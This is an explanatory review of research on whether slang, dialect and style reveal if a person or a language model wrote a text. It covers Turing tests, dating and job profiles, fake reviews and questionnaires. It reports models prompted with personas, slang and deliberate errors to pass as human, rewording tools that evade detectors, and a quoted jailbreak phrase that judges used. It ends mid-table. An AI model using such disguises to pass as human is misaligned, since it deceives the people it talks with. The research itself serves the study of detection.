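# Slang, dialect and style as clues to whether a person or a machine wrote a text

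## What judges are asked to do, and how a stylistic clue is tested

Many people judge whether a person or a language model wrote something by how it sounds. Suppose a woman in a text chat asks a stranger about their week and gets this (invented) reply: "ngl kinda dead, had 2 exams n slept like 4 hrs lol". She may well decide that a person typed it, because it has slang and no capital letters, and the chatbots she knows write in full sentences. Researchers test this kind of inference by giving people texts or conversations, asking them who is human, and comparing their answers with the truth.

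A judge is the person who decides whether a human or a machine wrote a text. In a conversation, the person or machine being judged is the witness. A cue is any feature of a text that a judge treats as evidence of who wrote it, and the cues here mostly concern register and dialect. A register is a way of using language that goes with a situation, such as texting a friend or writing a report. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) lists purpose, audience and mode (speech or writing) among the things that determine register. Colloquial language is the informal register of everyday talk, with its slang, contractions and spoken word forms. A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or social group and has its own grammar, words and spellings. Most people change register several times a day without changing dialect, but colloquial language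 and dialect are easy to confuse because both depart from textbook prose.

Cue use is how strongly a feature sways judges' verdicts, and cue validity is how well it separates human from machine texts. To measure cue use, a researcher can ask judges for their reasons, or check whether texts with slang draw more "human" verdicts than texts without it. To measure cue validity, she needs to know whether a person or a machine wrote each text, but she does not need the judges' verdicts.

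Plenty of evidence shows that judges use style. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online test in which judges based 35% of their decisions on linguistic style, more than on anything else. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, again found style to be the most common kind of reason, at 27%; one judge wrote "they had a typo". These figures don't show whether style is a reliable clue. They are also rough, because people do not always know what swayed them, and many judges in the 2025 test offered only a gut feeling.

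Agreement among judges does not show that their judgments are correct. Judges who have encountered the same chatbots will tend to form the same idea of machine prose, and if that idea is wrong or out of date, they will make the same mistakes. A hundred people who learned what a chatbot sounds like in 2023 could agree almost perfectly about a text from 2026, but their agreement would mostly reflect what they saw in 2023. When judging online profiles, people have relied on the same cues and still scored no better than chance.

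### Four kinds of task

In the simplest task, the judge reads one text and says "human" or "machine". Chance is the accuracy a judge would get by guessing, which is 50% when half the texts are human. But if 80% of the texts are human, a judge who answers "human" every time scores 80% without being able to tell human texts from machine ones.

A bias toward answering "human" distorts the results even when half the texts are human and half are machine-written. Suppose a judge ignores the texts and answers "human" at random 80% of the time. On average, she gets 80% of the human texts right and 20% of the machine texts, for an overall accuracy of 50%. Her results on the human texts alone would make her look skilled. The machine would also look good at imitating people, because its pass rate, the share of verdicts on its texts that are "human", would be 80%.

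The same arithmetic applies when a judge chats with one witness, although the judge can now ask questions. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave judges five minutes with either a person or a program. The judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, real people 67%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22%. GPT-4's rate should be compared with the rate for real people, not with 50%. With equal numbers of people and GPT-4 witnesses, judges who identified 67% of the people and 46% of the GPT-4 witnesses correctly would have an accuracy of (67 + 46) / 2, or 56.5%. This is slightly better than guessing, and a little better than the paper's title suggests.

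In the other two tasks, the judge reads a pair of texts, or chats with two witnesses at once, and must say which one is human. Chance accuracy is therefore 50%. A general tendency to answer "human" cannot bias the result, because calling one human means calling the other a machine. The machine's score in such a chat is its win rate, the share of rounds in which the judge picks it as the human. Turing's original 1950 proposal had this form. Jones and Bergen point to a further advantage: the judge can compare the machine with an actual person instead of with her idea of one. She still has little evidence to judge from, since the median game in the 2025 test lasted about four minutes and ran to eight messages.

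The format also changes how judges use a cue such as casual style. A judge who sees one text decides whether it is casual enough to be human, while a judge who sees two decides which is more casual. In a comparison, the judge can mistake a person who types carefully for the machine because the machine uses slang.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose 60% of human messages and 10% of machine messages are colloquial. If a judge sees 100 of each, 60 human messages and 10 machine messages will be colloquial, so a colloquial message has a 60/70, or 86%, chance of being human. A judge who labels every colloquial message human and every other message machine will correctly label 60 of the human messages and 90 of the machine messages, an accuracy of 75%.

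Now suppose someone instructs the machine to write like a student texting a friend, and its share of colloquial messages rises to 80%. The people still write 60 colloquial messages, but the machine now writes 80, so the probability that a colloquial message is human falls to 60/140, or 43%.

| Machine messages that are colloquial | Chance that a colloquial message is human | Chance that any other message is human | Accuracy of the rule "casual means human" |
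|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 31% | 75% |
| 80% | 43% | 67% | 40% |

In the last column, the judge's accuracy has fallen from well above chance to below it, even though she has used her cue in the same way throughout. She would now do better by reversing the rule and judging the stiff messages to be human.

In general, if *h* is the colloquial share of human messages, *m* the colloquial share of machine messages and *p* the share of all messages that come from people, then

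P(human | colloquial) = *hp* / (*hp* + *m*(1 − *p*)).

Under this formula, the cue is useful only to the extent that *h* and *m* differ. If they are equal, it is no help, however human slang may feel. The starting odds also matter. If only one message in five came from a person, the probability of a human writer in the first case would be 60% instead of 86%. A judge in a real conversation usually knows neither *m* nor *p*, since she cannot see the machine's prompt and does not know how common machines are.

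### Typing errors before language models

Programmers were exploiting this long before language models existed. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner Prize contest, held in Boston in November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. Ten judges typed to six programs and two people, and five of the ten took the winning program for a person. Its declared topic was "whimsical conversation", which made nonsense count as staying on topic, and the transcripts contain slips such as "therfore". Shieber complained that the contest rewarded "cheap tricks", including the "insertion of random typing errors". Three judges also took Cynthia Clay, a human participant who was chatting about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because no human would know so much. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman competed in a contest in London. Its makers presented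 it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with English as a second language, so that clumsy English and gaps in knowledge fitted the character. The University of Reading, which organized the contest, announced that a third of the judges had taken the program for human.

### Why chat assistants write formally

A modern chat assistant uses the same disguise for the opposite reason, because its ordinary prose is too tidy. A company first trains a base model to continue any text it receives, casual or formal. It then trains the model to answer questions and carry out requests, which is called instruction tuning. Much of the stiffness seems to come from this second stage.

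The best evidence comes from Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each of 12,000 human texts, ranging from podcast talk to academic articles, and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the models' text with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o used present participial clauses (as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") at 5.3 times the human rate, and nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate. The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 stayed fairly close to human rates, but the tuned versions did not.

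That before-and-after comparison is strong evidence that tuning is responsible, but it does not show which part of tuning, since companies do not publish the details. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that the preferences of the people who rate answers may matter, or that the kinds of task used for tuning, such as summarizing, may. Reinhart's annotated reading list, *llm style*, describes a 2026 comparison by Ming, Hernandez and Juzek in which tuning shifted vocabulary toward words of Romance origin, which they take to be a marker of formality and prestige in English.

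Default model prose also has a narrower range than human prose. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's ranged from formal and empathetic to curt and dismissive. A rude, clipped email is therefore decent evidence of a human author, but a courteous one is much weaker evidence of a machine, because plenty of people write courteous emails. Some of those people will also have had help from a model, which can change their style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models asked for minimal edits to a human draft still cut its pronouns by 31% to 56%.

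### What an instruction changes, and what it leaves alone

Models write formally by default, but they can write casually when a prompt calls for it, because base models learn from a great deal of casual writing and tuning does not erase all of it. A persona prompt gives a model a character and a manner of writing, such as that of a young person who uses slang. In live tests, such prompts have sharply raised machines' win rates.

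However, a model's prose still differs from human writing even when the model is given a long sample and explicitly asked to match it, as in the tests by Reinhart and colleagues. Nieth and colleagues gave seven open models prompts that described a situation, then measured 67 grammatical and lexical features of the output in five registers. Every model's output differed from human writing more than human samples differed from each other. The gap was much wider for spoken conversation than for how-to articles, and adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little.

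Studies of social media have found similar results. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models, most of them small, reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The prompts described the user the model was meant to imitate. A trained classifier still separated the replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy. Samples of the user's own writing made the replies modestly more realistic, but persona descriptions and further training on real posts did not. By contrast, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, found that further training on real tweets brought GPT-4o closer to human writers on almost every feature they measured. The two studies used different models and training methods, so both results may well be right.

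A persona prompt has a large effect in a live chat and little effect here, probably because the two kinds of judge attend to different things. A classifier can weigh dozens of small regularities across thousands of texts, while a person reading eight chat messages notices slang and missing capitals, which are the features an instruction changes most easily.

### How far the measurements carry over

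A list of machine-like features drawn from one model and one kind of text may not apply to another model or kind of text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compared 16 models and found that most moved English texts from an involved, conversational style toward an informational one. The size of the shift varied widely, and some models matched the original style closely at some settings. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), models matched human style better in English than in Czech.

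*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, examined 284 features in the output of 30 models across ten kinds of text. Most features helped with some models or genres and not others, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a fixed checklist. The exception was lexical richness, roughly how varied a text's vocabulary is. On unfamiliar genres and models, a classifier using only the three richness measures scored 89% on a scale where 100% is perfect, while one using all 284 features scored 81%. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) also reports that, in news prose, newer tuned models used a less varied vocabulary than either people or older base models. But vocabulary variety is a poor cue for human judges, because few readers could estimate it from a short message. El Attar and colleagues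 left persona prompts for later work.

The newest models differ from people in ways that have little to do with formality. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. All nine used more rare word combinations than people do, and more often gave lifeless subjects verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." One model told a user to "calendar it". A judge on the lookout for stiff, bureaucratic prose could read straight past that. (The human baseline for chat was film and television subtitles, which are scripted, so the exact gaps deserve some caution.)

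Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code rewards compression over clarity. As a proof of concept, they trained a small model with a length penalty, and it came to favor the shorter of two equivalent constructions, including some absent from its training. The pattern is already changing between releases, with Opus 5.5 scoring lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these hard-to-read features. In WHYY's public radio story *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, Reinhart reports that some of the older markers he measured in earlier versions of ChatGPT have also shrunk or disappeared.

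## Profiles on job, dating and lodging sites

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) was the first large study to compare the cues people use to identify machine-written text with the cues that actually distinguish it. In six experiments, 4,600 people read profiles from a pool of 7,600 and tried to tell whether a person or a model had written them. The profiles were short self-descriptions of the kind that users post on the lodging site Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance job site Guru. Real users had written some of them, and language models older than ChatGPT had written the rest.

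The three main experiments covered one site each. For Airbnb, 2,000 judges each read 16 profiles, half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-2. For each of the other two sites, 1,000 judges each read 12 profiles, half of them written by the larger GPT-3. Neither model was a chat assistant, and the researchers had trained them further on tens of thousands of real profiles from the relevant site. The models therefore wrote roughly as the site's users did, rather than in the formal prose that instruction tuning tends to produce.

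Judges were right 52.2% of the time about Airbnb profiles and between 50% and 52% of the time about the others, for an overall accuracy of 51.7%. Half of the dating judges were offered a $3 bonus, on top of $1.40 in pay, if they got nine of twelve right, but they scored 51.6%, against 51.4% for the rest. Half of the Guru judges learned after every verdict whether it was correct, and they scored 51.2%, against 50.3% for the rest, a difference that chance can explain. Twelve profiles gave them little practice to learn from, though, and feedback did help Czech readers in a later experiment. Personal background hardly mattered. Judges over 50 reached 53%, and people who knew more about technology did no better than anyone else.

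Judges still agreed with each other slightly more than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Jakesch and colleagues attribute this to shared but misleading cues, which seems right, though the overlap between judges is small. Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), overstates the agreement in the section heading "Low Accuracy, High Agreement".

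### From stated reasons to measured cues

To find the cues that judges shared, the researchers asked each judge to explain one verdict halfway through the task. Two researchers then sorted 800 of these explanations by theme. The content of the profile came up in 40% of them, grammar in 28% and tone in 24%. Judges tended to take a warm tone and specific details about family and life experience as signs of a person. They disagreed about errors, as Wikipedia editors and students also do. According to Jakesch and colleagues, 7% of explanations treated errors as a sign of a machine and 5% as a sign of a person. One judge suspected a machine because "There should be a comma after 'I'm Kellie'".

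Stated reasons are only a rough guide, so the researchers used them as ideas for about 180 features of a text. Software could count most of these, such as the share of contractions. Human readers had to judge whether a profile contained nonsense, repeated itself or had grammatical faults, so a separate group of 1,300 raters labeled the profiles for these three features, with two or three raters per profile.

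A statistical procedure then cut the list to the 15 most informative features, and the researchers fitted two logistic regressions. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while the other features stay fixed. In the first, the outcome was whether a judge suspected a machine, over 38,866 verdicts. This measures cue use. In the second, the outcome was whether a machine had in fact written the profile, over 4,690 profiles, which measures cue validity. (The judges answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted "not sure" as suspicion. Using the full scale gave similar results.)

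### The cues one by one

The table below gives the main results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the feature raised the odds of a machine, and a ratio below 1 means it lowered them.

| Cue | Judge suspects a machine | Machine wrote it | Judges' belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 1.105 | 1.233 | Right |
| Repetition | 1.083 | 1.470 | Right |
| Conversational words | 0.947 | 0.898 | Right |
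| Grammatical faults | 1.048 | 0.851 | Backwards |
| Rare word pairs | 1.042 | 0.666 | Backwards |
| Long words | 1.034 | 0.783 | Backwards |
| Contractions | 0.947 | 1.134 | Backwards |
| First-person pronouns | 0.925 | 0.992 (no clear link) | Unfounded |
| Family words | 0.910 | 1.014 (no clear link) | Unfounded |

No single cue had much effect on whether judges thought a machine had written a profile. Jakesch and colleagues write that grammatical faults made judges 5% more likely to say "AI", although profiles with such faults were 15% less likely to come from a machine. Those figures match the table, but they are changes in odds, and the changes in probability are smaller. Judges suspected a machine 46.2% of the time on average, and raising the odds by 5% takes that to 47.4%. If a profile starts with an even chance of being machine-written, lowering the odds by 15% takes it to 46%. The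 features also appear to be standardized, in which case each figure describes a typical increase in a feature, not its presence.

Nonsense and repetition were valid clues that a machine had written a profile. In one profile written by GPT-2, the host praised "the snow that we get to ski during the summer". Raters marked 13.6% of machine-written profiles as nonsensical and 12.7% as repetitive, compared with 9.6% and 7.1% of human-written ones. Judges gave repetition much less weight than it deserved.

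The people judging the profiles took grammatical faults, rare word pairs and long words as signs of a machine, but all three were more common in human profiles. Raters found grammatical faults in 19.6% of the human profiles and 14.8% of the machine ones. Rare word pairs were the most misleading cue. A likely explanation is that language models build text from probable next words, and the researchers' settings made improbable words even rarer, which favors common phrases. Real people describe unusual jobs, such as the Guru user who had edited a publication in "the petroleum and fluid handling equipment industry", a phrase full of long words and unusual pairs. If this explanation is right, the cue partly reflects how the researchers ran the models. El Attar and colleagues also warn that some linguistic cues may come from prompts or settings rather than from machine language itself.

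Casual style gave mixed results. Conversational words, a category that includes "yeah" and "okay", were more common in human profiles, so judges were right to treat them as signs of a human writer. Judges trusted contractions equally, but those were more common in machine-written profiles. The Stanford HAI article lists informal, conversational language among the cues that misled people, which is true of contractions but not of conversational words.

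First-person pronouns and family words influenced judges more than any of the cues they read backwards, but people and machines used both about equally. A model trained on dating and lodging profiles learns to use family words because many of those profiles mention spouses and children.

The researchers also estimated how well the judges could have done with the good cues alone. They tried a rule that called a profile machine-written if at least a third of its raters had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the judges. They conclude that judges could have matched the rule if they had relied only on those cues. This is a little generous, because the rule pooled the opinions of two or three raters and a judge has only her own. The score is also modest, and it depends on a weakness that was worst in GPT-2, the older of the two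 models.

### Profiles chosen to match the stereotype

If judges share beliefs about what sounds human, someone can exploit those beliefs. For the other three experiments, Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the earlier judges' verdicts. The predictions were right only about 58% of the time, but that was accurate enough to exploit the judges' beliefs. The researchers generated many new profiles with the same models, kept the fifth that the classifiers rated most likely to pass as human, and drew 100 of those for each site.

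New judges called these selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary machine profiles and 51.7% for real ones. On Guru, the rate for selected profiles was 71%. One of them opens with "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two" and adds that the writer is "very well at reading people". With equal numbers of real and selected profiles, these rates imply an accuracy of 43%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

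The same models wrote the ordinary profiles and the selected ones. The researchers chose outputs that fitted what people already believed about human writing, and did not instruct the models to write casually. This new experiment is the strongest part of the study because it tests the cues directly instead of inferring their effect from correlations.

### Slang and spelling in questionnaire answers

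Judges can do much better when the machine's register is wrong for the task. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, worried that people paid to fill in online surveys would have a chatbot do it. They took ten answers that people had written for an earlier survey. In one scenario, a robot car salesman offers a $5,000 car for $700, and the respondent explains whether to buy it. The researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 answer the same questions, then ran its answers through Undetectable.AI, which rewords machine text to evade detection software. Forty-two students in New Zealand judged all 20 answers and were right 76% of the time.

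Thirty-two of the 42 mentioned vocabulary. They took slang and informal words, such as "lemon" for a bad car, as signs of a human writer, and formal or technical words as signs of a machine. Twenty-two mentioned grammar or spelling and tended to treat errors as human because they thought an AI would not make them.

The first belief fits the texts. On a standard readability scale where higher means easier, the human answers averaged 80 and the machine answers 39. The second belief doesn't fit, because a grammar checker found 10 errors in the human answers and 13 in the machine ones. ChatGPT's original answers had none, so the students' idea of ChatGPT itself was accurate. The errors came from the rewording tool, which produced fragments such as "Therefore. My suggestion is that Salesbot should instead focus".

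Lebrun and colleagues did not test which cues drove the verdicts, as Jakesch and colleagues had done, so it is unclear how much vocabulary mattered. The study also used only ten pairs of answers, most of the students studied computer science, and the tool was set to its "University" reading level, which may have made the machine's answers easier to spot. Still, the contrast with the profiles makes sense, because GPT-3 had learned to write like an OkCupid user, while the reworded ChatGPT answers read like a report about a car.

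### What newer models changed

Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) followed up the profile study with GPT-4 and GPT-4o in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*. People and models wrote advice to a friend with relationship trouble, and new judges rated each text on the same five-point scale. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, here the chance that a random human text is rated more "human" than a random machine text, so guessing would score 0.5. Judges scored between 0.83 and 0.88 in three experiments. These scores are higher than a single judge would get, because they average the ratings of about three judges per text, but they are far better than any in the profile study.

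The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers told the model that its text should seem human-written, and the AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.69. The model replaced "dear friend" with "hey", dropped many of its long words and used more chat language such as "lol" and "haha". People who received the same instruction barely changed their writing and got no more "human" ratings than before. When the task was to describe a relationship, which is closer to writing a profile, the judges' AUC was only 0.60 even without the instruction.

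Rare wording was more typical of people in the GPT-3 profiles, but GPT-4 used rarer words than people did, so consistently that this measure alone would tell a random pair of human and GPT-4 texts apart 96% of the time. Judges who associated unusual words with machines were therefore wrong about the GPT-3 profiles and right about GPT-4's advice, without necessarily having learned anything in between. (The measures differ somewhat, since one study counted rare word pairs and the other rare words, and the kind of text changed along with the model.) People still made more spelling mistakes, 0.77 per 100 words against 0.12 for GPT-4, and the model made no more of them in texts meant to sound human, but judges hardly used spelling mistakes as a clue.

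Warmth was also a poor guide. Many judges in the profile study associated a warm tone with human writers. But when Kleinberg and colleagues told GPT-4o to show empathy, readers found its advice more empathetic, while judges rated it less human (2.62 out of 5, against 3.02 without the instruction).

Long words seem to have become a sign of human writing again, at least in one set of texts. In the short chats that *Represented but misread* (2026) examines, human messages had more long words than machine messages. The judges here were language models, and several treated long words as a sign of AI. One of them, Google's Gemma 3 12B, did so only after tuning. So tuned models can associate long words with AI, as people do, and be wrong for the same reason.

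With newer models, people are also still right only about half the time when the machine's style suits the kind of text. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, first studied 1,000 real Amazon reviews and found misspellings in more than half, along with words like "kinda" and "lol". They then told OpenAI's o1 model to write casually, use some slang and make about five mistakes per ten reviews. British judges who saw equal numbers of real and machine reviews were right 50.8% of the time. They took 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the fake ones to be genuine. The star rating swayed them most. They distrusted glowing reviews, which made them better at catching fake praise but worse at recognizing real praise.

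*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) compares scam text messages written by GPT-4 and by students. Judges cited formality, word choice, grammar and emojis as reasons for their verdicts, and were right 52.0% of the time. A classifier could still tell the messages apart after the researchers evened out emojis, capitals, punctuation and length. As with the profiles, the texts differed, but judges did not use the differences reliably.

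### A recognizable accent for machines

Jakesch and colleagues doubted that training people would help much, because what they learned might not work on the next model. They proposed instead that models either avoid language that people wrongly take as proof of a human author, "such as informal and colloquial speech", or write in their own dialect, which the researchers call an AI accent. Readers tend to ignore disclosure notices, but an accent is part of the text. Jeffrey Hancock, one of the three researchers, told Stanford HAI that people recognize a regional accent without mental effort, and suggested combining the idea with watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a text for software to find.

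Some evidence suggests that readers could notice such an accent. GPT-4's default prose came close to having one, and judges were good at identifying it. But one instruction removed most of it, and Undetectable.AI sells rewording as a service. A law could require companies to build in an accent, but it would do little about someone who runs an open model at home. The accent would therefore mark the machines whose operators don't want to deceive anyone, such as a hotel's booking assistant. It might even help operators who do, because readers used to the accent would be more inclined to trust a text without it.

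The proposal would also be awkward for people who write formally. If formal prose became the sign of a machine, their writing would carry that sign too. Much text also has more than one author. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, gave 21 people a Claude chatbot and asked for short essays on remote work. Most of the 41 essays contained at least one of the chatbot's replies almost word for word, but a few writers ignored it, and two worked with it at length and kept little of its wording. A stylistic sign would survive in the pasted essays and disappear from the rewritten ones, even though the writers used the same chatbot.

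## English-language Turing tests with a casual machine

Judges in English-language Turing tests have relied on style, including slang and spelling, even though, unlike someone reading a profile, they can ask questions. A judge can ask where the witness grew up, make a joke, or type gibberish to see how the witness replies. When deciding who was human, judges have often picked machines told to type like a young person over real people.

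The biggest of these tests was "Human or Not?", an online game that Jannai and colleagues ran in 2023. It drew over 1.5 million players, according to *Who are you?* by Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026). Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or with a model that had a persona prompt. Players were right 73% of the time about people and 60% about machines, so the machines passed in about 40% of their games. Jones and Bergen noted in 2023 that two minutes left little time for hard questions, and that players also had to show that they were human themselves. The game had no simple chatbot for comparison, so nobody could tell how many players were careless. When Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 one of the game's prompts in their own five-minute test, it passed in 21% of 43 games, about as often as the simple chatbot ELIZA.

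### A choice between two witnesses

The best-known result comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of their 2025 preprint. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego (average age 21) and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies (average age 39). Each person played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

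GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 each played with two prompts. The short prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also supplied the rules, recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as what the study paid. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the machine's win rate in each case.

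| Machine | Group | Short prompt | Persona prompt | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Students | 28% | 69% | 41 |
| GPT-4.5 | Prolific | 42% | 76% | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 | Students | 26% | 45% | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 | Prolific | 47% | 65% | 18 |

Across both groups, the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%. GPT-4o with the short prompt won 21% of its games, and ELIZA won 23%.

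GPT-4.5 would have won about half its games if judges had been unable to tell it from a person. Its 73% win rate means that they could tell the two apart to some extent, but usually mistook the machine for the person. Llama's overall 56% is less impressive because it combines a rate clearly above half among Prolific workers with a rate among students that chance can explain.

With the short prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In UC San Diego's article *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so. That fairly describes these two models with this one short prompt. The persona prompt also had an advantage, since Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models and kept what worked best.

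They later repeated the test with 205 Prolific workers and 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the same persona to GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%. Llama had won 65% of its five-minute games on Prolific, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, but the drop could also be due to chance. GPT-5's result is harder to compare with GPT-4.5's earlier 76%, because both the model and the game length had changed.

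### What judges asked and what they went by

Judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games mostly made small talk. They asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of conversations, and about opinions, feelings or humor in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined judges would, in only 12%.

The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or about human experiences, such as being in love, worked worst. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. The two tests used different formats and machines, so the figures are not directly comparable, but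 a judge who had learned from the earlier test to ask about human experiences would have been poorly prepared for the later one.

Judges cited linguistic style most often, in 27% of verdicts, but those verdicts were not among the most accurate. Conversational flow came next, at 23%. Judges were most accurate when they relied on how a witness handled questions or on a gap in the witness's knowledge. One judge chose a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know". Such ignorance is hard for a model to fake because it has to predict which facts an ordinary person would lack.

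The earlier tests help explain why judges relied on style so often even though it was not especially useful. In 2024, 43% of the reasons judges gave concerned style, but they took the same features as signs of both humans and machines. An informal tone and spelling errors were among the top reasons for calling a witness human, while being "overly informal" or forcing a persona were among the top reasons for calling one a machine. Some of the witnesses called machines for those reasons were people. Jones and Bergen had seen the same split in 2023, when judges suspected witnesses who seemed too formal or too casual, too wordy or too brief, or whose grammar was too good or unconvincingly bad.

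The 2023 reasons also contain a more direct clue about slang. Judges who took a machine for a person often mentioned its slang or abbreviations. Judges who correctly recognized a person rarely did, and more often mentioned a believable life story. Slang was therefore a reason that judges gave mainly when they were wrong. This is what one would expect if the machines used more of it than the people did, as in the second row of the worked example, where a casual message is more likely to come from a machine. (Jones and Bergen counted the reasons and not the slang itself, so this is an inference about the messages.)

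Judges could also mistake a witness for a human when it used no slang but did not behave like an assistant. In the 2026 test, some chose ELIZA over a real person because it seemed sarcastic or because, as one put it, "I don't think AI would be so rude." ELIZA just turns a user's statements into questions, and people used to polite, helpful chatbots can mistake its lack of politeness for a human trait.

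### Reading someone else's conversation

People often read strangers' conversations online without joining in. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) tested whether such readers are worse at telling people from machines than the judges who ask the questions. First, 111 students played 616 games in which a judge chatted with a single witness. Then 50 other students from the same pool each read 50 of the transcripts and gave their own verdicts.

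Most of the machines were versions of GPT-4o with different prompts. Readers judged the version told to write informally and make spelling and grammar errors to be human 84% of the time, compared with 64% for a sarcastic, moody version and 30% for a version told only to persuade the judge that it was human. They judged real people to be human 73% of the time, significantly less often than the informal version. The rate for ELIZA was 12%, so readers were not judging every machine to be human.

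In one transcript from this study, a judge was 100% confident that the informal version of GPT-4o was a person because it "used texting language, like 'hbu' and 'prob'" ("how about you" and "probably"). In another, a judge was equally confident that a human witness was a machine, partly because the judge thought nobody would bring chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving dinner and partly because the replies seemed "too robotic".

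Readers correctly identified 73% of the human witnesses and 53% of the machines. The original judges correctly identified 71% and 60%. Overall accuracy was 60% for readers and 64% for the judges, but answering "machine" every time would also have scored 64%, because 64% of the games had a machine witness. Averaging each group's rates for humans and machines to account for this imbalance gives 63% for readers and about 66% for the judges. Both groups could tell people from machines to some extent, and being able to ask questions seems to have helped the judges surprisingly little.

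In Rathi, Taylor and colleagues' *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024), people who read the conversations were about 16 percentage points less accurate than the judges who had held them. But the readers and judges came from different populations, which could explain the gap. When Rathi and colleagues drew both from the same pool of university students in 2025, the gap fell to four points, and readers agreed with the original verdict 68% of the time, up from 55%. Students at the same university probably share an idea of how people text and how chatbots write.

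Readers also agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.54, compared with 0.07 for the people who judged online profiles). Some of this agreement arose because nearly everyone correctly identified ELIZA as a machine, but much of it arose because readers made the same mistake about the informal GPT-4o.

The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the transcripts, and it did worse than the students. It called 81% of the witnesses human and was right 49% of the time. It judged the informal version of itself to be human 95% of the time. In its explanations, it cited an informal tone as a sign of a person and perfect grammar as a sign of a machine much more often than the students did.

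### How much of this was slang?

The 2026 test shows that the persona prompt made a difference, because judges were assigned machines at random and the same model won far more often with the persona than without it. But the persona changed much more than slang, so the result doesn't show that slang was the reason for the wins.

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) print the whole prompt in *Inverse Turing Bench*. One part makes the witness a 19-year-old who likes video games, is "a bit nerdy and introverted", always stays calm and doesn't try very hard to seem human. The witness lacks "expansive world knowledge" and doesn't pretend otherwise. A separate part sets the style. The witness never ends a sentence with a period, leaves out apostrophes, usually answers in fewer than five words, and is sometimes dry. It uses slang like "fr" (for real) and "ngl" (not gonna lie), but not in every other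 word, and it sometimes asks a question back.

Any of these instructions could have raised the win rate. Very short answers give a judge less to examine and avoid the long, helpful explanations that people associate with chatbots. Limited knowledge weakens one of the judges' better clues. A witness that doesn't try to prove anything seems less eager. Comparing the persona with the short prompt measures only the combined effect of the instructions, so the 37 points that GPT-4.5 gained can't be divided among them.

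In the UC San Diego article, Bergen attributes the machines' success to making mistakes as a person would. This may well be part of the reason, but the experiment did not test it. The style instructions call for missing apostrophes and periods, but not for misspelled words.

Jones and Bergen's 2023 study is the closest to a test of errors alone. They took three prompts and changed only how many spelling and grammar errors the model should make.

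| Prompt | Fewer errors | More errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sardonic character | None: 20% of 90 games | Few: 24% of 90 games |
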